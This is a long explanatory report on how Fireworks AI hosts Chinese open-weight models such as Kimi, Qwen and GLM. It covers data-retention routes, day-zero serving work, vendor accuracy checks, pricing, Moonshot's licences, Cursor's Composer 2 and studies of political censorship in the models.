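# Fireworks AI's hosting of Chinese models: Kimi, Qwen and GLM

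## How Chinese models reach Fireworks, and how quickly

Fireworks AI is a US company that runs AI models for other businesses. Lin Qiao and other former Meta engineers who had worked on PyTorch, a machine-learning toolkit, founded it in 2022. Customers send text or images to Fireworks' servers, which run a model on them and return the answer. Customers pay by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. In July 2026 the company announced that it had raised $1.505 billion at a valuation of $17.5 billion (Fireworks, 2026). It reported annualised revenue of over $1 billion, about five times the figure a year earlier, and traffic of more than 40 trillion tokens a day.

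Most of what Fireworks sells starts from models that other companies trained. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, though the licence may set conditions. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest ones, and three of these developers matter most to Fireworks: Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi; Alibaba, which makes Qwen; and Zhipu, also called Z.ai, which makes GLM. Fireworks is an inference provider for their models, meaning that it runs the trained models on servers it operates to answer requests, so Moonshot, for example, takes no part in a request that Fireworks answers with Kimi.

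### Where a request goes

A programmer at an American company might ask Kimi K3, the flagship model Moonshot introduced in July 2026, to find a bug in a file of company code. The request includes the code, so the choice of service determines who can read it.

The programmer could go straight to Moonshot. Beijing Moonshot Technology operates Kimi's consumer service and commits in Moonshot AI's *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026) to following China's Personal Information Protection Law and Data Security Law. Conversations are stored on servers in mainland China, according to Moonshot AI's *Data Usage and Sharing*, and users can opt out of having Moonshot train on them. Businesses that buy Kimi through its programming interface (API) may be served from outside China. The reseller page Opper's *Moonshot AI* names a Singapore company as the operator of that service and describes the hosting as global.

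A second possibility is a router, a service that forwards requests to other companies' servers instead of running the model itself. On OpenRouter, a large router, Chinese models handled 119.1 trillion tokens in the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). The programmer's file goes to OpenRouter and then to a host OpenRouter picks, and the answer returns the same way, so two companies handle the code. OpenRouter records metadata such as token counts, scans requests to detect child sexual abuse material and sorts a small anonymous sample of prompts by topic, but it logs prompts only if the customer opts in. The host has its own storage rules, which OpenRouter considers when choosing a host only if the customer tells it to. Customers can turn on a setting that limits requests to hosts with a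 zero-retention policy.

If the programmer sends the file directly to Fireworks, neither Moonshot nor a router receives it. Fireworks offers zero data retention, a commitment not to store prompts and answers after it has served a request. According to its *Zero data retention*, prompts and answers for open models exist only in volatile memory while the request runs, or for several minutes longer if the system is caching the prompt for reuse. Fireworks does log metadata, and it makes two exceptions that are easy to miss. The Batch API, for jobs that can wait, has to store the customer's dataset. The Responses API, an interface modelled on OpenAI's, stores whole conversations for up to 30 days unless the customer switches this off.

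Zero retention is a promise about storage that customers can't verify from outside. It limits what an intruder could find afterwards, which became a practical concern when Fireworks suffered breaches in October 2026. It doesn't determine where the servers are. Fireworks introduced US-only endpoints for its pay-per-token service with Kimi K3, according to its launch announcement, so customers who need their data to stay in the United States have to ask for them.

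The promise still has commercial value because not all leading closed models come with it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires business customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data retention, while OpenAI was testing a way to look for misuse without keeping the data.

The fourth route is Microsoft Foundry, the model marketplace in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which sells Fireworks-hosted models to Azure customers. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), Microsoft handles purchasing, identity, billing and governance, while Fireworks supplies the inference engine and the capacity. Azure's usual data protections do not apply, which makes this the route most likely to surprise a buyer that already trusts Azure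 with its data. Microsoft Foundry's *FW-Kimi-K3*, the listing for Kimi K3, classes the service as a non-Microsoft product and warns that customer data "will be sent outside of Microsoft systems" and that Foundry's commitments on data residency do not cover it. The listing for Zhipu's model, Microsoft Foundry's *FW-GLM-5.2*, has the same terms. In effect, the programmer's file goes to Fireworks' servers as it does on the direct route, but Microsoft is also a party to the transaction.

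### What a host has to do before launch

Hosts compete to offer models on the day their developers release them, which is called day-zero support. This takes a lot of preparation for a model as large as Kimi K3.

A host first needs the model's weights, which anyone can download once the developer publishes them. That can be enough. Umans, a small host, reports in *Kimi K3 from day zero* that it served the model on release day without a partner agreement, using open-source serving software that added support the same day. Larger hosts often start sooner. vLLM (2026), an open-source project that makes such software, described its work on Kimi K3 five days before the date Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. By then a few deployment partners, each approved by both Moonshot and the vLLM team, were already testing the release candidate. Baseten, a competitor of Fireworks, worked with the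 software teams during this preview window. Fireworks probably had early access too, since its launch-day post quotes a customer, the product lead at Mercor, on how well Kimi K3 had run on Fireworks.

Then the model has to fit on the chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most of the network consists of 896 blocks called experts. Each token passes through only 16 of them, along with some shared parts, and so uses about 104 billion parameters. This saves much computation but no memory, since the next token may need any of the other experts. Umans puts the weights at about 1.56 terabytes, slightly more than the 1.536 terabytes of fast memory in a standard server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, and the host also needs memory for customers' requests. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* gives the minimum as eight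 of the larger B300 chips or sixteen B200s, and Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more. Few companies want to buy that much hardware for one model, which is a large part of why they rent from a host.

The serving software also needs changes, and the hardest for Kimi K3 was to prefix caching. On each turn, a coding agent sends its whole history again, including instructions, files and earlier steps. A host that saves its intermediate results for this repeated opening (the prefix) can skip most of the computation. This is easy in a conventional model, because the software stores a separate entry for every token and can reuse however many match. Most layers of Kimi K3 instead use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps one running summary and overwrites it with each new token. To resume from a given point, the host must have saved the summary at exactly that point.

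Saving the summary after every token would take far too much memory, since one layer's summary takes as much room as the ordinary entries for a few thousand tokens. But if it is saved rarely, two requests could share nearly all of their text and still have no saved point in common. The vLLM and Moonshot engineers got around this by separating the size of the memory blocks from the points at which the software looks for a match. The software can now save a summary partway through a block and copy it before a new request builds on it, so the original stays intact for the next one. More matches mean lower bills for customers, because hosts charge much less for cached input.

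Fireworks runs its own serving software and wrote its own low-level code for Kimi Delta Attention, so vLLM's account describes the kind of work involved but not exactly what Fireworks did.

### Whether the answers match the developer's own

Two hosts can run identical weights and give answers of different quality. Moonshot learned this after it released Kimi K2 in 2025, when users complained about tool calls, the structured messages a model uses to have outside software run a search or edit a file. One faulty message can make a long task fail. Some of the trouble came from the chat template, which formats a conversation's messages as a single stream of tokens for the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises users to use only versions of Kimi K2 with corrected templates.

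Moonshot AI responded by testing the hosts and publishing the scores. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service. One measure is how often the two agree on whether to call a tool. The other, schema accuracy, is the share of tool calls in the required format. In the round of 15 November 2025, Fireworks scored 100% on schema accuracy for both models tested, with all 1,703 calls valid on Kimi K2 Thinking and all 1,453 valid on the September version of Kimi K2. Together, another US host, scored 84.6% and 72.0% on the same two models, and Google's Vertex service scored 85.8% on K2 Thinking.

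A host can get a perfect format score by blocking any token that would break the format, as Moonshot recommends, so the score is limited evidence that the host is serving a model properly. Groq, a US chip company that also hosts models, scored 100% for format on the September model but only 69.5% for agreement on when to call a tool, where Moonshot requires 80%. Fireworks met the agreement threshold on both models, which is better evidence that it was serving them properly. The thresholds allow for randomness, because repeated runs of Moonshot's own service agreed with each other only about 76% of the time on K2 Thinking and 84% on the September model.

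Moonshot AI widened the programme in 2026 with Kimi K2.6. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks, including image reading, long mathematical answers and a full coding task. Moonshot also offers hosts early access to models so that they can find faults before customers do.

A model may still need repairs after Fireworks launches it. Fireworks' *The Benchmark Gap* describes faults in the launch of Kimi K2.5. The model sometimes stopped in the middle of its reasoning, before making a planned tool call. Fireworks engineers fixed this after consulting Moonshot. Under launch-day load, a misconfigured gateway also returned empty replies marked as successful, so customers' software did not retry. Fireworks reports that its service later matched Moonshot's own across the verifier's tests.

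In an outside comparison, *Moonshot vs Fireworks for Kimi K3 frontend agents*, Wang (2026) had an agent rebuild 20 web page designs three times through each provider. The visual similarity scores were 0.762 for Fireworks and 0.758 for Moonshot, a gap far too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size. This rules out a large difference in quality in either direction, but not a modest one. In a separate test of 30 short requests to each provider, the median wait for the first token was 1.42 seconds for Fireworks and 3.17 seconds for Moonshot. Wang sent the two sets of requests one after the other from a single machine, so network conditions may account for part of that difference.

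### How fast the models arrive

Fireworks promised in its July 2026 announcement to support major open releases "within hours of launch". The known dates fit that claim, though most come from Fireworks.

| Model | Developer's release | On Fireworks | Who vouches for the Fireworks date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | Date unknown | – |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Date unknown | – |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | Date unknown | – |
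| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | By 15 November 2025 | Moonshot, which tested it there |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | Same day | Fireworks only |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Date unknown | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Catalogue entry of 17 April 2026 | Fireworks only |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 12 June 2026 | Same day | Fireworks only |
| GLM 5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Same day | Fireworks only |
| Kimi K3 | Weights due by 27 July 2026 | Same day as the weights | Fireworks; TechNode reported it on Foundry on 30 July |
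| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Weights out by 5 November 2026 | Unclear whether Fireworks serves it | – |

The release date for Kimi K2.5 comes from *Kimi K2.5*, a page in the model directory LLM Stats, and Fireworks claimed day-zero support. For Kimi K2.7 Code and GLM 5.2, both dates come from Fireworks' dated list of posts. The entry for Kimi K2.6 is weaker evidence, since a company can create a catalogue page before or after customers can use the model. The strongest outside evidence is for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot tested on Fireworks no more than about two weeks after release, and Kimi K3, which an outside publication found on sale within days. Qwen 3.7 Plus is the exception to the day-zero pattern. Its weights are not public, so Fireworks runs it under a licence from Alibaba.

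With Kimi K3, day zero also came to mean the day the weights were published, not the day the model was announced. Moonshot announced the model in mid-July and published the weights one to two weeks later. The vLLM team had proposed the gap so that its engineers could prepare with a finished model instead of a moving deadline, and it urged other developers to do the same. Until the weights came out, customers who wanted Kimi K3 generally had to buy it from Moonshot. If other developers copy the practice, hosts will still offer models on day zero, but their customers will wait longer after each announcement.

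Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November, when Moonshot released the weights on Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). vLLM supported the model on the first day, so the software a host would need already exists.

Fireworks also withdraws models quickly. It removed Kimi K2.6 from its shared pay-per-token service on 25 September 2026, about five months after the model appeared. Fireworks' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) directs users of that service to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. Customers who rent dedicated chips can keep running the old model.

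### What a task costs

Fireworks, a US host, charges the same as Moonshot for Kimi K2.7 Code: $0.95 per million input tokens, $0.19 per million cached input tokens and $4.00 per million output tokens.

Suppose a coding agent reads 2 million tokens over a session, 80% of them cached, and writes 100,000.

- Cached input: 1.6 million tokens at $0.19 per million comes to $0.30.
- New input: 0.4 million tokens at $0.95 per million comes to $0.38.
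- Output: 0.1 million tokens at $4.00 per million comes to $0.40.

The session costs about $1.08 in total. Without caching it would cost $2.30, which shows why engineers worked so hard on saving prefixes. Fireworks' Priority tier, which protects requests during congestion, costs about 50% more and would bring the session to about $1.63. When Kimi K3 launched, Fireworks advertised half-price processing for jobs that can wait, but those jobs run through the Batch API, so customers who take the discount give up zero data retention.

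Price lists are a poor guide to how the cost of these models compares with that of a closed American model, because models use different numbers of tokens on the same job. Kimi K2.7 Code costs nearly the same per token as K2.6 but uses about 30% fewer tokens on reasoning. Cost per task is a better measure, and Fireworks published such figures for the larger Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On 480 software engineering tasks, Kimi K3 cost about $0.52 a task and got 92.7% right, while Opus 5 cost $1.05 and got 94.8% right. On 83 command-line tasks, Kimi K3 cost $0.35 a task and got 81.9% right, while Opus 5 cost $1.61 and got 85.5% right. Fireworks, which sells Kimi K3 and ran the tests itself, describes the two models' performance as "matching", which is generous because Opus 5 scored higher on both sets. Kimi K3 is still cheaper after accounting for the difference in accuracy, at about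 $0.43 per solved command-line task compared with about $1.88 for Opus 5.

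## Who uses the models, and on what terms

Low prices explain part of the demand for Chinese models. Many customers also want to change a model, which they can do only if they or their host hold the weights. A company can fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on new data or tasks, to make a cheaper, specialized model that it sells under its own name. The developer's terms determine what the company may do with the new model and what it must disclose. Moonshot tightened its terms during 2026.

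### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor, an American company that sells an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. The launch post called the model "frontier-level" for coding and gave prices and benchmark scores but did not say which model it was built on, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

Within hours, a developer who posts as Fynn found out which model Cursor's Composer 2 was built on. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* describes how Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a local proxy server and read the model's name, "accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast", in an outgoing request. Anysphere develops Cursor, "k2p5" stands for K2.5, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning. The name also hinted that Fireworks was the host, because Fireworks' catalogue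 uses the same pattern, with "p" in place of the decimal point. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and it soon blocked it again.

A Moonshot employee publicly questioned whether Cursor was complying with the Kimi licence, then deleted the post. On 20 March Moonshot congratulated Cursor from its official account and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks' platform "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, 2026). Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger said that not mentioning Kimi at launch was "a miss".

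The employee's question was about a paragraph that Moonshot added to the MIT licence, a short and permissive standard text, when it released Kimi K2.5. A commenter copied the paragraph into the discussion thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*. It requires companies to "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in the user interface of any commercial product that uses the model or a derivative of it and has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Moonshot had used the same wording for Kimi K2.

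Cursor appeared to be well over the revenue threshold. The newsletter Natural 20 cited reports of $2 billion in annualised revenue, which is about $167 million a month, or eight times the threshold. Cursor had made Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5 further, so it would be hard to argue that the model was not a derivative.

A separate contract could still have permitted Cursor's use of the model. A copyright holder that offers a public licence to everyone can also give a particular company different terms. Moonshot could, for example, have allowed Fireworks to supply Kimi K2.5 to customers without the display requirement. Cursor would then have relied on Fireworks' contract instead of the public licence.

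Moonshot's statement fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The companies have not published the contract, so outsiders can't tell who signed it, when it took effect, what anyone paid or whether it waived the display rule. VentureBeat describes the use as commercially licensed but also suggests that Cursor may not have met the attribution requirement at first, and both could be true.

Cursor has since been open about the base model. *A technical report on Composer 2*, a post by Rush on Cursor's site, names Kimi K2.5. Cursor also used Kimi K2.5 for the next version, Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

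### What Fireworks did in the training

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes that training and Fireworks' role in it.

Cursor first continued the model's pretraining on a large dataset made up mostly of code. Then came reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each coding task several times, software scores the attempts, and the training system adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts takes a great deal of inference, since a single one can involve reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. Cursor hired Fireworks for this part. The two companies' systems worked together in a loop:

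1. Fireworks' servers ran the current version of the model while it worked on tasks in copies of the Cursor environment, which Cursor hosted.
2. Cursor's training cluster used the scored attempts to update the weights.
3. Cursor uploaded the changes to shared cloud storage after every training step.
4. Fireworks' clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded the changes, rebuilt the model and carried on, sometimes in the middle of an attempt.

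Sending only the changes made it practical to spread the work across continents. Kimi K2.5 has just over a trillion parameters, but each update compressed to a few gigabytes. Fireworks AI says this cut transfer size by more than 98% and that its clusters were never more than minutes out of date.

The mixture-of-experts design caused a subtler problem. Fireworks' inference software and Cursor's training software round numbers slightly differently, which can send a token to different experts in the two systems. The trainer would then learn from probabilities that didn't match those that had produced the attempt. To prevent this, Fireworks' software recorded which experts had handled each token, and Cursor's trainer reused those choices unless they looked implausible.

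Fireworks supplied a large, specialised service, while Cursor designed and ran the training. Federico Cassano, a research lead at Cursor, told Fireworks that his company would rather have its engineers improve the training than "spin up an inference effort".

Robinson's figure for compute doesn't show how much of Composer 2's ability came from Moonshot. Test scores are more informative, though Cursor ran most of the tests. On CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of software repair tasks, it rose from 65.1 to 73.7 in Cursor's setup, but Moonshot had reported 73.0 for the unmodified model in its own setup. Cursor's training clearly made the model better at working inside Cursor,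 but the evidence that it improved the model's programming in general is weaker.

### Qwen 3.7 Plus and licensed weights

Alibaba announced Qwen 3.7 Plus, a model that handles text and images, on 1 June 2026 without publishing the weights. Several services listed it within hours, and Fireworks followed about eleven days later with its own copy. Fireworks AI's *Qwen 3.7 Plus on Fireworks* explains that Alibaba had licensed Fireworks to host the weights on Fireworks' own servers. With licensed weights, the developer keeps the weights private but lets a named host run them under contract.

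For a customer that only wants to send requests, this works much like an open-weight model. Requests go to Fireworks and never reach Alibaba. Fireworks concedes that routed listings may be cheaper, but says its data handling, speed and reliability justify the higher price.

Fireworks offers fine-tuning of Qwen 3.7 Plus only on request, and customers can't export the tuned weights, so they have to run the tuned model on Fireworks. The restriction makes sense for Alibaba, because a tuned model contains nearly everything in the original, and exporting it would amount to publishing the original.

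Fireworks had already served private weights under licence for business customers, and it names Cursor and Notion as examples. It describes offering such a model to every developer on its platform as relatively novel. The companies have not published how long the licence lasts, how they divide the revenue or what would happen to tuned models if the licence ended.

### The Kimi K3 licence

With Kimi K3, Moonshot tried to keep the benefits of publishing weights while charging the companies that sell access to them. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, the first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest, and open releases later made the company known abroad. But other hosts were earning revenue from Moonshot's models, and Moonshot lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone itself. It had to pause new sign-ups after the K3 launch.

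Moonshot AI's licence for the weights still lets anyone download, run, modify and sell copies of the model without paying a fee, but it sets conditions for two kinds of business.

- **Hosts.** A company that sells "Model as a Service" needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in total revenue over any 12 months. The term covers selling inference or fine-tuning in a way that gives the buyer meaningful control over inputs, parameters or training data.
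- **Large products.** A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name Kimi K3.

Both conditions set a threshold of $20 million, but for hosts it applies to total yearly revenue, including revenue unrelated to Kimi. Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" and notes that almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Fireworks's revenue is about fifty times the threshold.

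The licence also exempts internal use of Kimi K3 from both conditions, whatever the company's size. Products that build the model into specific features don't count as Model as a Service, and neither do services that only relay requests to someone else's servers. Microsoft's customers could already buy Kimi K3 in July because Fireworks supplied the inference, as TechNode reported. The exemption for relaying requests may explain why those sales could begin while Microsoft's own negotiations with Moonshot were still at an early stage in late August.

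Those negotiations are the best indication of what a host might pay under an agreement. Reuters reported in *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon*, published by The Jerusalem Post, that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the three companies' revenue from K3 services. The sources were anonymous, and the parties had not agreed on the split, access to data or how to audit token counts. Moonshot had signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms, which the sources did not name.

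Fireworks may have a separate commercial agreement with Moonshot, since it could not lawfully sell Kimi K3 under the public licence alone. It advertises "Commercial agreements with leading open model labs" on a Fireworks AI product page, but its K3 launch post doesn't mention one with Moonshot. Its competitor Together AI (2026) announced a partnership with Moonshot on 29 July that covers Kimi K3 and all of Moonshot's future open-weight models.

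Whether Fireworks has an agreement also matters to its customers, because the Kimi K3 licence waives both conditions for customers who use the model through Moonshot's own products or through "certified inference partners". If the Kimi K2.5 licence had included this exemption and Moonshot had certified Fireworks, Cursor could have cited it in March. The K3 licence doesn't define or list these partners, so a company with a large product on Fireworks would be wise to get written confirmation that Fireworks is one before leaving the Kimi name off its interface.

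### What a customer keeps if the supply ends

A host can drop a model, as Fireworks did with Kimi K2.6 on its shared service, or a developer can end its contract with the host. In either case, whether the customer can keep using the model depends on who holds the weights and which licence covers them.

| Model | Fireworks stops serving it | The developer ends its agreement with Fireworks |
|---|---|---|
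| Kimi K2.5 | The customer can run the weights itself or use another host | Fireworks can continue under the public licence, and large products have to display the name |
| Kimi K3 | The customer can run the weights itself or use another host that has an agreement | Fireworks has to stop selling it, but the customer can still run the weights or switch hosts |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | The customer can turn to Alibaba for the standard model but loses its tuned version | Same result |

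Cursor is in a strong position because it holds the finished weights of Composer 2, which it trained on its own cluster, sending updates to Fireworks. If Fireworks withdrew, Cursor would keep its model but would have to find or build another inference service, which would be expensive and slow. If the partnership with Moonshot ended, Cursor could keep using Kimi K2.5 under the public licence but would have to display the Kimi K2.5 name.

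A company that tunes Qwen 3.7 Plus would keep its training data, its tests and what it had learned about the task, but it would have to repeat the training on another model, with no guarantee of the same result.

Kimi K3 falls in between. Its licence has no expiry date and no clause that lets Moonshot revoke it, so a customer that has downloaded the weights could in principle run the model itself. Few customers would have enough hardware to do so. Most would need another host, and any host large enough to be useful would need its own agreement with Moonshot. A customer with a large product would also have to check that the new host counts as a certified partner, or else display the Kimi name.

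Moonshot can also set new terms for each model. A company that built on Kimi K2.5 keeps the old terms for that model but has to accept the successor's terms to upgrade.

### How many companies use them

The most specific of Fireworks' customer stories is about Genspark, which makes AI agents for research and documents. According to Fireworks AI's *Kimi on Fireworks*, Genspark fine-tuned a Kimi model with reinforcement learning and within a month had 12% better quality than leading closed models, 33% more tool calls and 50% lower costs. These are the companies' own figures, and the page doesn't identify the closed models or the measure of quality. More tool calls may mean more thorough research, but they are not an improvement in themselves. The cost saving is the easiest claim to believe because it is consistent with the price differences others have found.

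Harvey, a legal AI company in San Francisco whose investors include OpenAI, had previously adapted closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On 20 August 2026 it announced its first in-house model, Harvey Tenet, made by further training Kimi K3. Harvey says that Tenet outperforms Kimi K3, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on long legal tasks and uses fewer tokens than the base model, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI投资的美国AI公司转用中国开源模型* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the South China Morning Post.

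The report doesn't mention Fireworks, so Harvey is evidence of demand for Kimi K3 but not for Fireworks' hosting. Harvey said training took two months on about 150 Nvidia B300 chips, but Moonshot published the K3 weights less than four weeks before the announcement. Either Harvey had early access or it was counting work on an earlier base model.

The new licence could also affect Harvey, which wants law firms to be able to build and deploy their own specialised models. If that means letting firms tune Kimi K3 on their own documents, Harvey could count as a seller of Model as a Service and need an agreement with Moonshot, unless it works through a certified partner.

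Individual cases can't show how common this is, and the public usage figures are incomplete. The weekly figure from People's Daily for Chinese models on OpenRouter works out to about 17 trillion tokens a day, but that alone doesn't give their share of OpenRouter's traffic. Fireworks reported 40 trillion tokens a day for all its models, so a great deal of use never passes through OpenRouter.

OpenRouter's data can't show which models Fireworks' customers use, because it covers only the requests that OpenRouter's own customers send, which are spread over many hosts. It leaves out companies that connect directly to Fireworks, rent dedicated chips there or buy through Microsoft Foundry. Companies with steady, heavy traffic have the most reason to do so, and their choices may differ from those of developers who use a router to try out many models. Custom models also complicate the count. A tally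 by name would list Composer 2 as a Cursor model, even though it is derived from Kimi.

Fireworks appears never to have published a breakdown of usage by model. It reports total tokens and gives occasional hints, such as that Qwen models with 8 billion parameters are among the most popular small models for fine-tuning on its platform. Chinese models therefore seem important to Fireworks' business, but any estimate of their share would be a guess.

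There is better evidence on why American companies choose these models. According to VentureBeat, Cursor had few alternatives when it was choosing a base model. Meta had delayed its largest Llama 4 model indefinitely, and Google's open Gemma 3 models stopped at 27 billion parameters. OpenAI's largest open-weight model used only 5.1 billion parameters per token, compared with 32 billion for Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat infers that this difference mattered to Cursor. Cursor's technical report gives more general criteria: coding knowledge, how well a model predicted Cursor's own code, how well it kept track of state, and how efficiently it would run.

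The AI policy researcher Simon Hedlin drew a similar conclusion from Harvey's decision in August. He regretted that the United States was "lagging behind in developing frontier open-weight models", Chen (2026) reported in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. American open-weight models do have large users. An AT&T vice-president said that open models, including Nvidia's Nemotron, handled about 40% of employees' AI queries. But that is everyday office use, where a smaller model may be good enough. Cursor and Harvey each wanted to compete with the best closed models in a specialised field, and both started from Kimi.

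## Censorship and security: what a US host changes

A company that builds on Kimi through Fireworks takes on three risks: its data could reach the developer in China, the model could behave badly because of how the developer trained it, and Fireworks could lose the data. Hosting in the United States largely removes the risk of data reaching China. It does not change the model's behaviour, and it makes the customer depend on how well Fireworks protects its own systems.

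### Data reaching China

A prompt sent directly to Fireworks doesn't pass through the developer's servers, and the weights can't contact anyone by themselves. Two narrower routes remain.

One way company data can still leak is through the customer's own software. An AI agent may have permission to open web pages or send email. If the model generates a web request that contains company data, the agent software will send it, wherever the model runs. Customers can limit this by restricting the tools and addresses an agent can use.

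The host's contract with the developer could also give the developer access to customer data. Data access was one of the unsettled points in Moonshot's reported talks with the large cloud companies. A developer that takes a share of revenue needs token counts, which reveal little. Customers with confidential work should still ask whether a host has agreed to pass on anything more.

### Filters and trained behaviour

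A Chinese model may avoid a political subject because the developer's service runs a filter, separate software that blocks requests or answers. The model may also have learned in training to refuse or to give the official line. Another host that runs the same weights gets the trained behavior without the developer's filter.

Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, tested models on 2,967 questions about company annual reports. A filter on Moonshot's own API rejected 20 of the questions to Kimi K2.6 as "high risk". Eight were about Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Six were about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. The model answered all 20 when Spörer sent them to the same Moonshot backend through a third-party proxy, so the weights can't have caused the rejections.

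Kimi K3 shows both effects. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) asked models in English to write social media posts, each making one claim. Fifty of the claims were uncontroversial political claims, and 50 were factual claims critical of China, such as that its military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Each request had four wordings. The table gives the share of requests that produced a post making the claim without weakening it.

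| Model | Uncontroversial claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical requests to Kimi K3. Even if the model had written all 55 posts, its score would have risen only to about 52%, so more than half of the gap must have another cause, most likely training. Customers of a US host would avoid the filter but probably not the rest of the gap. Chinese models also differ from one another. GLM 5.2's score fell less on China-critical claims than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

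### What tests of the weights found

The cleanest way to isolate the effects of training is to download a model's weights and run them without the developer's service. The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has done this with several Chinese models. In its censorship test, CAISI asks open-ended questions and measures how many Chinese Communist Party talking points each answer matches.

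The DeepSeek version of the test had 190 questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading party narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for US models.

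CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of questions, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those for V3.1. Kimi matched about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It matched 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. An American company that uses Kimi for English-language work would see much less of this behaviour than one that uses it to answer customers in Chinese, even if both buy it from Fireworks.

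Newer models show the same pattern. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the model evaluation company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to models including Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 Max and GLM-5.3. Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, but the difference was much larger for the Chinese models. Apart from DeepSeek's latest, recent Chinese models rarely refused to answer. They often endorsed official positions instead, which a user is less likely to notice than a refusal. Such answers probably come from training, because a filter that blocks text can't easily produce them.

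Chinese models generally leaned less towards official positions when Ozerov told them they were deployed in the United States, and usually also when they ran inside software for coding agents. A host or customer can easily state the location in the system prompt. But some models, as well as OpenAI's latest image model, also used official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China in routine tasks, where nobody would be checking for political content.

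CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) describes research in which Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests. CBS names Airbnb and Uber among the American companies that use Qwen.

### Whether further training removes it

Customers can fine-tune many open-weight models, so they can try to train out the political behaviour, though results so far are mixed. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A second model, trained on the first one's outputs (distillation), answered that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

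Distillation doesn't always have this effect. *R1dacted* (2025) ran 10,030 prompts on sensitive subjects through six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and found refusals there too. *Guided Intelligence*, from the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, reports that in the agency's tests, developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove the party's guidance. Ozerov found that some fine-tuned versions of Qwen leaned less towards official positions, but the original lean could still appear. A developer can easily correct the answers to questions it thinks of, but may leave the rest unchanged.

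Another method, steering, adjusts the model's internal signals while it runs and needs no retraining. *Refusal Steering* (2025) applied it to Qwen3-Next-80B, which had refused to discuss what young Chinese people think of their political system. The steered model gave a balanced answer rather than an anti-Chinese one. But steering requires control of the serving software, so a customer that only sends requests to Fireworks can't do it alone.

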